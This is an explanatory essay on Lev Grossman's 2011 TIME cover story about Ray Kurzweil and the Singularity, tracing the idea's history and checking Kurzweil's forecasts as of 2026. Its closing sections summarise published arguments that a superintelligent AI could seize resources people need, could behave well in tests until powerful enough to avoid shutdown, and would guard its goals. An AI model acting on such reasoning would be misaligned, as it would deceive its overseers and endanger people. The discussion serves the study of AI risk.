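# Lev Grossman's 2011 TIME cover story on Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity

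## Lev Grossman, Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity before 2011

"2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" is a magazine article by Lev Grossman about the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity, a predicted point when machines smarter than humans change civilisation so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. TIME (2011) put it online on 10 February and made it the cover story of the issue dated 21 February. Grossman reported Kurzweil's forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and asked general readers to treat it as a serious hypothesis. He also told them that each AI system then working could do only one narrow thing, such as play chess. Readers in 2026 can compare those forecasts with what happened. The article also shows how a writer for a mass-market magazine explained smarter-than-human machines, and how much space he gave to their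 dangers, more than a decade before conversational AI came into everyday use.

### A book critic on the technology beat

Grossman came to the subject from literature. He finished a literature degree at Harvard in 1991 and began a doctorate in comparative literature at Yale, which he left after three years without a dissertation. "I set about gradually turning myself into a journalist," he wrote in a biographical note on Fantasy Book Review's *Best 100 Fantasy Books of All Time*. He worked for several dot-coms and sold freelance pieces on books, technology and culture to the Village Voice, Salon, the New York Times and others. He also produced timedigital.com, TIME's personal-technology site, according to the publisher's biography on Open Road Media's *Lev Grossman* page. In 2010 he told the online magazine Jewcy that "being a web producer," temping and graduate school were among the "un-fun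 things" that had used up his twenties.

TIME hired Grossman in 2002 as its book critic and one of its lead technology writers, and he still held both jobs when the Kurzweil article appeared. His technology reporting was mostly about business and consumer products. In 2007 he wrote that he kept his TIME blog, which was about geek culture, to "blow off steam when I'm sick of writing tech-biz-gadget stories". The award nominees he posted there included a novel by Vernor Vinge, who named the Singularity. By late 2010 Grossman was writing longer pieces about the people behind the technology. Longform's *Lev Grossman* page lists a November story on what became of the programmers who built Napster and BitTorrent. In December, two months before the Kurzweil cover, TIME ran his profile of its Person of the Year, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg.

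He wrote novels throughout. NC State's *5 Questions With Lev Grossman* says that the hero of *Warp* (1997) has trouble telling *Star Trek* from reality, and that *Codex* (2004) is about uncanny links between a fourteenth-century book and a computer game. *The Magicians* (2009), set at a college of magic, made his name. He told the science-fiction magazine Locus that he wrote it on nights and weekends while working at TIME, and that it received 32 rejections.

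Grossman saw a connection between the two kinds of work. A novelist who cares about contemporary life, he told Jewcy, needs "a pretty strong layman's grounding in our technology", because technology is so much of what is happening to people. He wrote about Kurzweil as a layman himself, a critic and reporter with no background in computer science. He had also been telling literary readers for years to drop their prejudice against genre fiction, and in *The Critical I* (2006), an interview for the National Book Critics Circle, he asked for more serious reviewing of it. He makes a similar request in the Kurzweil piece, which perhaps grew out of the earlier one. The Singularity sounds like science fiction, he writes, but the reader should suppress the "intellectual gag reflex" and evaluate it soberly.

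### Where the idea came from

Grossman called the Singularity "newish" and traced it to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Later writers use the term superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far above the best human minds in practically every field. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

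His full sentence says the machine will be the last necessary invention provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition, and Grossman's quotation stops just before it. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* makes the same cut, although MIRI is a charity founded to work on the safety of superintelligent AI (it appears in the TIME article under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute).

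Barrat gives some of the paper's history. Good had broken German codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, and had helped to build and use early computers there. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, a room-sized machine that learned to recognise simple visual patterns by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial neurons. He came away thinking that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine, and two years later he gave the first of the talks on which he based the paper. He opened it by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one by the end of the twentieth century. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for decades, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

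Good never used the word "singularity". Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own account in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He put it into print in the magazine Omni in January 1983. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The comparison is about prediction. Physicists' ordinary rules fail inside a black hole, and a forecaster's rules would fail once somebody cleverer than the forecaster took over the inventing. Vinge first felt this as a problem in his own fiction. He thought a novelist could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed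 a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He cited as a forerunner the mathematician John von Neumann, whom a colleague remembered talking in the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. But Vinge thought von Neumann had meant very fast ordinary progress, and wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." He kept the same dates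 in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), notes for a talk in July 2010, seven months before the TIME cover.

Kurzweil made the idea popular. He was an engineer before he was a futurist. He built the first print-to-speech reading machine for blind people, worked on music synthesisers and speech recognition, and received the National Medal of Technology in 1999. His book *The Singularity Is Near* became a best seller in 2005. It rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress is exponential, not linear. In a sentence from the book that The New York Review of Books quotes, Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 and described it as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". Vinge's Singularity is the arrival of something smarter than people, which leaves their future in doubt, whereas in Kurzweil's, people themselves are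 transformed and the growth of knowledge brings immortality within technical reach.

### Two arguments with one name

By 2011, then, two different arguments went under the name of the Singularity, and it helps to keep them apart when reading Grossman.

Kurzweil's argument is an extrapolation. He measured how much computing power a fixed sum would buy, found that the amount had doubled every couple of years for a century, and extended the curve to predict a date. That date depends surprisingly little on how powerful the brain is. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority of the participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority suspected that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, the smaller gap takes about twenty years to close and the larger about sixty-six, so a ten-million-fold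 disagreement about the brain moves the date by less than half a century. The argument's weak points are its assumptions that the curve will continue and that somebody will work out what to run on the hardware once it exists.

Good's argument is about feedback and doesn't depend on a curve. It requires a machine, however it is built, that is better than people at designing machines. It also requires that improvements not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, an assumption that Good's famous paragraph does not argue for. If each redesign yields half the gain of the one before, the total gain is never more than twice the first, and the process levels off. If each redesign multiplies the machine's ability by the same factor as the last or a larger one, that ability grows without limit. Good wrote "unquestionably" at exactly the step that depends on this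 assumption. His argument also gives no date. His guess about the twentieth century was a separate judgement, and it was wrong.

Someone can hold either view without the other. The Singularity Institute expected an intelligence explosion but said it did not know when. It suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would not be solved just by Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Vinge used both arguments. He estimated his dates from the hardware trend and defined the Singularity by the runaway growth of intelligence. He added that the software would probably take many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only after the hardware was well past the brain's. He also described how the Singularity might never happen. In that scenario, engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware performance would level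 off early in the 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up.

Grossman combines Kurzweil's and Good's arguments within a few paragraphs of the TIME article. He writes that computers are getting faster at an increasing rate, so they may one day match human intelligence, after which "they would take over their own development". That last step is Good's kind of reasoning, while the rest is Kurzweil's. Evidence for or against Kurzweil's curve has little bearing on whether computers would take over their own development once they matched human intelligence.

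### The press before TIME

Journalists had written about the Singularity long before the TIME cover. Wired ran a piece on Vinge and the end of the human era in January 1995, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early predictions about the internet. Within science fiction, the word was already a target for jokes. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1994 magazine that described excited talk of the Singularity as the symptom of an illness. Coverage of Kurzweil came later. When the TIME cover appeared, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Isn't It Time to Focus on the Real Future?* wearily listed its predecessors: Wired in 2008, Newsweek in 2009 and the New York Times in 2010.

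The Times article, a long feature in the Sunday business section in June 2010, drew the sharpest reply. The science journalist John Horgan, who had debated Kurzweil at a 2008 conference on the Singularity, called it an "enormous puff piece" in *Singularity Schtick*, a post on Scientific American's blog network. On the science, he disputed Kurzweil's claim that reverse-engineering the brain is manageable. Kurzweil had reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to only about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent the past decade or two uncovering deeper layers of complexity. He pointed to how little medicine had gained in the ten years since the first draft of the human genome, and to failed drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

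Horgan's reply was strong on medicine and immortality, because Kurzweil's promises there depended on biology becoming tractable soon. It was much weaker on machine intelligence, because Horgan did not discuss whether engineers could build a capable machine without copying a brain, and he did not address Good's argument. His suggestion that Kurzweil might be "spouting it" to sell books and supplements is a guess about motive.

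Horgan also complained that the Times reporter had implied the Singularity deserved respect because clever and successful people believed in it. He knew clever and successful Catholics and Buddhists too, and did not find resurrection or reincarnation any more credible for it. Eight months later, Grossman's TIME story made some use of the same appeal, so the criticism applies equally to it. Grossman mentions the "very smart people" who accept the idea, the money that people are spending to understand it, and Google's sponsorship of Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil co-founded. Vinge answered the religious comparison in 2010, noting that journalists always ask about a "Rapture of the Nerds" but that one can find religious analogies in every direction, because the technology touches the deepest questions about mind.

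So TIME did not break the story, but it brought it more readers and put it on the magazine's cover. Grossman told Jewcy in 2010 that the circulation was "three point something million", an offhand remark by an employee that is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The cover also ran in the European, Asian and South Pacific editions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In 2006 Grossman had told NBCC that writing for TIME was like climbing into the robotic exoskeleton at the end of *Aliens*, which was big and unwieldy, "but it amplifies one's puny human strength".

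Grossman did not fully control how TIME presented his work. When his profile of the novelist Jonathan Franzen made the cover in August 2010, somebody else wrote the cover line, and Grossman saw it at a meeting and approved it. He may have had no larger part in the line for his Kurzweil story, "The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which emphasized Kurzweil's promise of endless life over the machines that were supposed to deliver it.

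## How the article argues for 2045, and how its forecasts have fared

Grossman opens the story with Kurzweil's appearance on the television game show *I've Got a Secret* in February 1965, when he was 17. Kurzweil played a short piece on the piano, and the panel had to guess his secret. A comedian correctly guessed that a computer had composed the music. Kurzweil collected $200 and demonstrated the computer, a desk-sized machine of noisy relays with a typewriter attached. Grossman writes that the panelists found Kurzweil's age more remarkable than his computer.

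Grossman takes the scene as a sign that the line between human and artificial intelligence is blurring, because people think of composing as something only they can do. It is a good opening but weak evidence. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, describes the program as composing in the style of classical composers. A program can do that by recombining patterns and still be useless for everything else.

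Kurzweil took up forecasting around 1980 because an invention can fail by arriving too early, and he wanted to know what the world would be like by the time he finished a project. So he plotted how much computing power, in millions of instructions per second, $1,000 would buy. The trend held when he extended the plot back through vacuum tubes and relays to 1900.

That long run is the strongest part of the argument, because Moore's law describes only the microchip and could end with it, while a curve that spans several technologies suggests that when one reaches its limit, another takes over. Kurzweil found similar curves for the cost of sequencing DNA, the cost of wireless data, the number of internet hosts and the number of nanotechnology patents. He generalised them into the law of accelerating returns. Some of these curves are better evidence than others. A count of patents, for example,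 mostly measures how many people file them.

The general law is also much harder to test than the computing curve, because nobody has a unit for "progress" in general. In a line quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil says the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress. That figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate.

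Kurzweil used the curves to predict that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s and that computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade. He set the date of the Singularity at 2045, when the artificial intelligence created would equal about a billion times all the human intelligence that existed in 2011.

Grossman supports Kurzweil's credibility as a forecaster by citing praise from Bill Gates. Rennie had examined Kurzweil's record a few months earlier and was less impressed. By Kurzweil's own count, 102 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book were entirely or "essentially" correct, where "essentially" meant that they would come true within a few years. Rennie objected to how Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil had said that computers would disappear by 2010. That was false if taken literally, and if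 it meant only that small devices would be everywhere, it was already true when he said it.

### How much depends on the doubling time

Readers can check the article's curve against a comparison near its end. Kurzweil likes to point out that an average cell phone costs about a millionth as much as the computer he used at MIT 40 years before and is a thousand times more powerful. A dollar therefore buys a billion times more computing, which is about 30 doublings in 40 years, or one every 16 months. Grossman earlier gives the rate as a doubling "every couple of years", which makes only 20 doublings, or about a millionfold gain. That is a thousand times smaller than the gain in Kurzweil's comparison.

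Kurzweil has since given a figure that implies a rate between the other two. On LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* page, he says computing per dollar has increased 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, which implies a doubling about every 18 months. The table shows all three rates projected from 2011.

| Doubling time | Gain over 40 years | Gain from 2011 to 2045 | Year when the gain since 2011 reaches 45 million |
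|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 million | 130,000 | 2062 |
| 18 months | 110 million | 7 million | 2049 |
| 16 months | 1 billion | 45 million | 2045 |

An error of seventeen years, though small in the history of civilisation, is large for Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045 and 114 in 2062.

Grossman also writes that exponential curves rocket "toward infinity", but an exponential curve has a finite value on every date. To reach infinity on a particular date, a curve's doublings would have to get shorter, each taking, say, half as long as the last, so that infinitely many fit into a limited time. As Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024, an exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Since no point on a straight line is special, 2045 is only the year when the curve passes a level that Kurzweil picked.

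Even that level is hard to reach from the article's other numbers. Suppose intelligence is proportional to computing power and machines together match all of humanity at the end of 2029. Between then and the end of 2045, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 256-fold at the slow rate and about 4,000-fold at the fast one. Bigger budgets, better software or faster doubling would have to supply the remaining factor of at least 250,000, and Grossman does not break the estimate down.

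More computing power does not by itself make a computer intelligent. A chess program on a computer a million times faster plays better chess, but it still only plays chess. Kurzweil planned to get the software for intelligence by copying the brain, so that step comes first in his timeline. His critics mostly attacked this part of his argument.

### Whether the brain is too complex to copy

Grossman reports an objection from the biologist Dennis Bray, who spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the movement's annual conference. Bray argued that the proteins in a cell can take an enormous number of chemical states, so a cell can store far more about its past than an electronic switch can. Kurzweil challenged biologists to name a mechanism in the brain that software could not model or match. That is a fair reply, because a large number of states means a simulation needs more computing power but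 doesn't make it impossible. He added that his critics were "underestimating the power of exponential growth", which is a worse reply, because it assumes that understanding of the brain grows the way computing power does.

Bray, the main dissenter in TIME, was more optimistic about what machines could do than the article suggests. In *Brain vs. Machine*, published a month after the cover, Bray (2011) said he thought machines could match human performance at any specified intellectual task within a decade, though he made an exception for sentience. He therefore expected capable machines at least as soon as Kurzweil did, but disagreed with him about the route. He thought science was "still in the dark ages" on whether machines work like brains, and he called it fatuous to represent a synapse, with its hundreds of kinds of protein, by a single line of code.

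The biologist PZ Myers had attacked the same plan in August 2010, in a post that Gizmodo ran as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He wrote that biologists could not yet work out how a protein folds from its sequence, and that this was only the first step. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He said he had cited the genome's small size to show that the brain's design is simpler than people think. He added that much of the brain is repetition, with the cerebellum repeating one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple.

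They were arguing about different quantities. Kurzweil is right that a short recipe for brains exists if a genome and an upbringing reliably produce one. But the recipe is short only because a living cell already contains the chemistry needed to carry it out, and engineers have no software equivalent of that cell. Kurzweil had granted part of this in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he estimated that the brain's wiring holds a million times more information than the genome.

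Myers had a stronger point when he complained that Kurzweil had no baseline. Kurzweil had not measured how much neuroscientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning it, and without those numbers he could not use a doubling time to predict when they would know enough. The neurologist Steven Novella, who thought Myers too harsh, raised a related problem in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Sequencing the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as sequencing the first, so faster machines finished the job quickly. In speech recognition, by contrast, each small gain in accuracy seemed to take far more effort than the last. If each further 1% takes ten times more effort, Novella's illustrative figure, then tools that double in power every two years need nearly seven years to deliver it, so exponential growth in the tools produces slow,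 steady progress on the problem.

In October 2011 Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves turned this into a general principle, the "complexity brake", in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review. Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. They also argued that fast hardware would not help without the right software, which nobody could write without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

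AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument of Allen's article into steps. The software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen's article has to rule out all three by 2045. Its case against the first two is reasonable. It offers little against the third except that AI research seemed far from the goal and was not speeding up. AI Impacts pointed out that such claims cannot show that researchers will miss a given date without any measure of the distance or the speed. Myers had made much the same complaint about Kurzweil.

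### Staying alive until 2045

Kurzweil had personal reasons to care about the date. His father died of heart disease at 58, and he developed type 2 diabetes at 35. In 2011 he was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day. He said his diabetes was essentially cured and his body was about 20 years younger than his actual age. These are his own estimates, and he could not tell which of the pills, if any, were working because he took so many together. He aimed to live until superintelligent machines could repair his body or move his mind into something more durable.

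The British biologist Aubrey de Grey, the article's other advocate of long life, hopes to achieve it through regenerative medicine rather than wait for machines. He divides ageing into seven kinds of accumulated damage and hopes to repair each. He compares this to keeping a vintage car running, although a body has to be repaired while it is still working.

As proof that "there's actual science going on here", Grossman describes an experiment with telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which otherwise get shorter each time a cell divides. He writes that Harvard researchers administered it to mice suffering from age-related degeneration, and the mice got younger. He doesn't say what caused the degeneration. The review *Management of multicellular senescence and oxidative stress* explains that the researchers bred the animals from mice that lacked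 telomerase, which deteriorate early because their telomeres are short. The researchers had also added a telomerase gene that a drug could switch on. They gave the mice the drug rather than the enzyme, and the mice then made their own telomerase. Their tissues recovered to about the condition of those in young, healthy mice. A second review, *Cellular Senescence as the Causal Nexus of Aging*, also describes the mice as genetically engineered to be deficient in telomerase.

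This was still a striking result, because it showed that severe damage of this kind is reversible. But the treatment restored a missing enzyme and repaired the harm done by its absence, so the result did not show that extra telomerase would rejuvenate an animal that had aged normally. Telomerase also helps cancer cells live so long, which Grossman mentions only briefly. *Resolving Geroplasticity to the Balance of Rejuvenins and Geriatrins* describes the treatment as unsuitable for people for that reason. The risk may depend on the method, since *Cellular Senescence* also reports a drug that lengthened telomeres in mice without causing more cancer.

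### The forecasts in December 2026

The article's boldest forecast, which failed, came from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran the Blue Brain project in Lausanne. He had simulated about 10,000 neurons from a rat's brain and hoped to have a complete virtual human brain in ten years. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, over eight million times as many. Even if computing power doubled every 16 months, the same budget would buy only about 180 times as much after ten years. Kurzweil was sceptical because somebody would then have to educate the simulated brain. In 2013 the European Union granted a billion euros over ten years to the Human Brain Project, which Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) described as an attempt at the first full simulation. The ten years ended in 2023, and as of December 2026 nobody has simulated a whole human brain.

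Nobody has reverse-engineered the human brain either, so the mid-2020s forecast has failed as TIME printed it. Kurzweil may have grounds to dispute the wording. Six months before the cover story, he told Myers that scientists would understand the brain's "basic principles of operation" within two decades, or by 2030. Novella noted at the time that a phrase like "basic functions" is vague enough to let Kurzweil claim success whenever he likes.

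Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by the end of the decade has three years left and looks far more plausible than it did in 2011. Grossman listed driving cars, writing books and making witty remarks at parties among the things such a machine would do. Cars now drive themselves in city traffic, and general-purpose language models hold conversations, write books and software, and prove new mathematical theorems. His description of AI as a collection of narrow specialists is out of date. Kurzweil does not say the forecast has come true yet. In a January 2026 podcast summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he kept his 2029 date for artificial general intelligence and thought people would not be convinced in 2026. He also has a $20,000 bet with software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029.

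Kurzweil deserves credit for his 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. As he remembers it, about 80% of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that such machines would come but thought they would take a hundred years. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, likens superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. That comparison doesn't fit Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, which hasn't moved since 1999 and is now three years away instead of 30.

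Engineers made this progress by training very large artificial neural networks on enormous quantities of text, without first learning how people think. Kurzweil had expected scientists to work out how the brain operates and engineers to build the result. Such networks take their name and a loose idea from biology, but Bray had already called the resemblance "purely superficial" in 2011. This history also counts against Allen and Greaves, who thought such software would require a deep understanding of cognition. Myers had named protein folding as a first step towards simulating a brain, but the order was reversed in 2020, when AlphaFold, a neural network built by Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

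Cheap computing mattered, as Kurzweil said it would. Nobody could have afforded to train these models at 2011 prices. But AI companies also spent far more on computing than anyone did in 2011, and a curve of how much computing $1,000 buys doesn't show that increase in spending.

Kurzweil now forecasts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life for every year that passes. In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said it would arrive around 2032, first for the people who look after their health most diligently. This is a more modest forecast than the one on the TIME cover, because people would still die of accidents and infections. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, found that most anti-ageing work was still limited to cell studies, animal trials or preliminary research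 in people, and that much of it was aimed at particular diseases of old age.

Kurzweil has also kept the 2045 date, but he has changed his prediction for that year. In TIME, it was the year when machine intelligence would reach a billion times all human intelligence. At MIT, he said that people would by then have merged with AI, through molecule-sized robots that enter the brain in the 2030s, and that "our intelligence" would expand a millionfold. Even if that happened to everyone alive, the total would be roughly a thousandth of the 2011 figure. He seems to think the merger has begun. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that putting language inside a machine has "already been done", and he counts it as people expanding who they are.

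## How the article describes the Singularity movement and the danger from AI

Grossman also describes the people who take forecasts like Kurzweil's seriously, whom he calls Singularitarians. He presents them as a small, intense, worldwide subculture whose members think in very long spans of time and aren't afraid of sounding ridiculous. He adds that far from all of them follow Kurzweil, and that they disagree about what the Singularity means and how it will happen. He doesn't explain these disagreements, one of the largest of which was over whether people would survive the Singularity.

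### The Singularity Summit of August 2010

Grossman describes one gathering of the movement, the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He calls the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". The people he lists include computer scientists, neuroscientists, an expert on the minds of grey parrots, and the magician and debunker James Randi. An android chatted with visitors, and campaigners for seasteading, the founding of self-governing floating communities in international waters, handed out pamphlets.

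Other visitors also found the event hard to categorize. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* compared the opening reception to an early twentieth-century Viennese coffee house. Fight Aging!'s *A Selection of Singularity Summit 2010 Coverage* (2010) quoted another account that called the Summit "a weird beast", part science lectures and part networking.

They differ more over what people talked about. Grossman writes that life extension was the most discussed topic after AI. Fight Aging!, which had good reason to look for it, found only one or two presentations that touched on the science of longevity. The programme on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page supports this, since about three of the twenty talks dealt with ageing, death or regeneration, judging by their titles. Grossman may have been describing conversations in the corridors, but his emphasis suited a cover story about immortality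 better than it reflected the programme.

A reporter would have seen little on that programme to suggest that the organisers were afraid of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and chief theorist, spoke on "Simplified humanism and positive futurism", and its president, Michael Vassar, on "The Darwinian method". The subject was easier to find in other years, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom lectured on AI and existential risks (2006) and Yudkowsky on open problems in friendly AI (2011). The executive director later wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* that the Summit had been part of twelve years of "movement-building", meant to attract supporters and find potential researchers. So the Institute was partly responsible for Grossman's impression.

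Grossman also missed the start of an important company, though he could hardly have known it. Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London, gave a talk at the conference on building artificial general intelligence. His opening slide carried DeepMind's logo, which was the company's first public appearance, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Business Insider reports that he got his minute at a party at Thiel's home, where he talked about chess. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised, and Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014.

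Hassabis told The Independent that he was not a Singularitarian, that the idea was "a bit Californian", and that AI was still very far from being dangerous. He has since changed his mind about how far off that danger is. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June, he said people would look back in ten years and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies and called for regulation.

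### The Institute and the University

Grossman's facts about the two organisations he mentions are mostly accurate. He writes that Thiel is an adviser to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which holds the annual Summit that Kurzweil co-founded. According to MIRI, the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Summit at Stanford in 2006, so Thiel was more than an adviser. He was also less worried than the Institute's staff. Hodson writes that in a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

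Grossman's description of Singularity University is a little generous. He calls it three years old, but it was founded in 2008 and taught its first students in the summer of 2009. He writes that NASA hosts it, which is true in the sense that it rented space on a NASA site. Google was indeed a founding sponsor, along with Nokia, Autodesk and others, but it later ended its grant of $1.5 million a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Singularity University*. Grossman also calls Larry Page Google's chief executive, a job Page did not take over until April 2011. These errors are small, but renting space from NASA and receiving money from Google give the Singularity less authority than Grossman suggests.

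The two organisations had quite different purposes, though a reader would probably take them for branches of one enterprise. The University taught graduate students and executives to use fast-improving technology, whereas the Institute wanted to prevent one such technology from killing everyone. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Institute in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. None of them appears in the TIME story, and neither does Vassar.

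### Two hundred words on danger

The article spends about 200 of its roughly 4,900 words on the danger from AI. Early on, Grossman lists theories about what smarter-than-human machines might do. They might merge with people, prolong their lives or house their minds as software, or they might "turn on humanity and annihilate us". He returns to the danger only late in the piece, where Kurzweil admits that some risk is unavoidable because nobody knows what such a machine "would choose to do". Grossman writes that the machine might not feel like competing with people for resources, and that the Institute wants to make sure AI is friendly. He then concludes that a species that brings a stronger rival into its habitat is making "a basic Darwinian error". If taken seriously, this is an argument against building the machines at all, but in the next paragraph he gives Kurzweil's reasons for not trying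 to stop them.

Grossman's wording makes the danger a matter of the machine's mood, in that it might turn on people or might not feel like competing with them. "Friendly" then sounds like a description of temperament, and some people at the Summit used it that way. The roboticist David Hanson, who spoke on characters and friendly AI, told The Independent that people would pick fights with robots they didn't regard as family, so he built robots that people could love. The Institute, however, used "friendly AI" as a technical term for a machine whose motives are benevolent and stay that way while it rewrites itself. A machine might have such motives without being charming, or the reverse.

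### The argument that the article left out

The Institute had published its case the year before in a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). The paper dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and argued instead that a superintelligent machine with access to data networks and robots could take the energy, materials and space people need to live. For example, it could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes. If using that energy served its goals better than keeping people alive, people would be unlikely to survive.

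A machine could endanger people without disliking anybody. Suppose its only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would produce more digits, and more power stations would run more computers. The goal gives the machine no reason to leave farmland for growing people's food. Yudkowsky (2008) made this argument well before Grossman went to the Summit, in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book. He noted that people are made of atoms that a machine could use for something else.

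There are two further claims about why the problem would be harder to correct. A machine with the wrong goals might behave well until it was powerful, because people who recognised its goals would shut it down before it could achieve them. Good behaviour in early tests would prove little. The machine might also improve itself faster than researchers and governments could respond. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that improvements might become harder to find as the easy ones ran out, but they expected a surplus of cheap hardware to speed up progress once somebody had written the software.

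They also answered Grossman's point that nobody can predict the behaviour of something smarter than themselves. You can't tell whether the chess computer Deep Blue will beat Garry Kasparov by inspecting it, but you might see that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Engineers might likewise know what a machine is trying to do without knowing what it will do. The machine would also have reason to keep its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. If engineers could give the machine good goals at the start, it would try to preserve them through every change it made to itself. By the same reasoning, a machine with bad goals would preserve those too.

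The hard part was saying what good goals are. Human values are complicated, and people cannot list them just by looking inward. Values also change. A machine built with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that the machine could learn values by studying people and aim at what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This was a research programme, and nobody had a method for carrying it out.

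The argument shows that a machine could kill people without malice, but not how likely this is, and the Institute said at the time that predicting a good or bad outcome was not its job. The argument also assumes that the machine would pursue some goal without limit. Yudkowsky and colleagues asserted that many AIs would tend to do so, citing the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. A machine with one modest goal, or one that carried out an instruction and stopped, would have no obvious use for all the energy on Earth. The proposed remedy has held up less well than the warning, because Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined code whose aims an engineer could inspect and perhaps prove things about, while engineers now train neural networks whose aims nobody can inspect that way.

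### NPR and The Independent

Other journalists had little trouble learning about the danger. Vassar, who hosted the Summit, told The Independent that there were two competing scenarios, one in which robots would kill you and everyone you love and one in which you would live forever. He said clever people could make a strong case for each. TIME's cover presented only the scenario in which people live forever.

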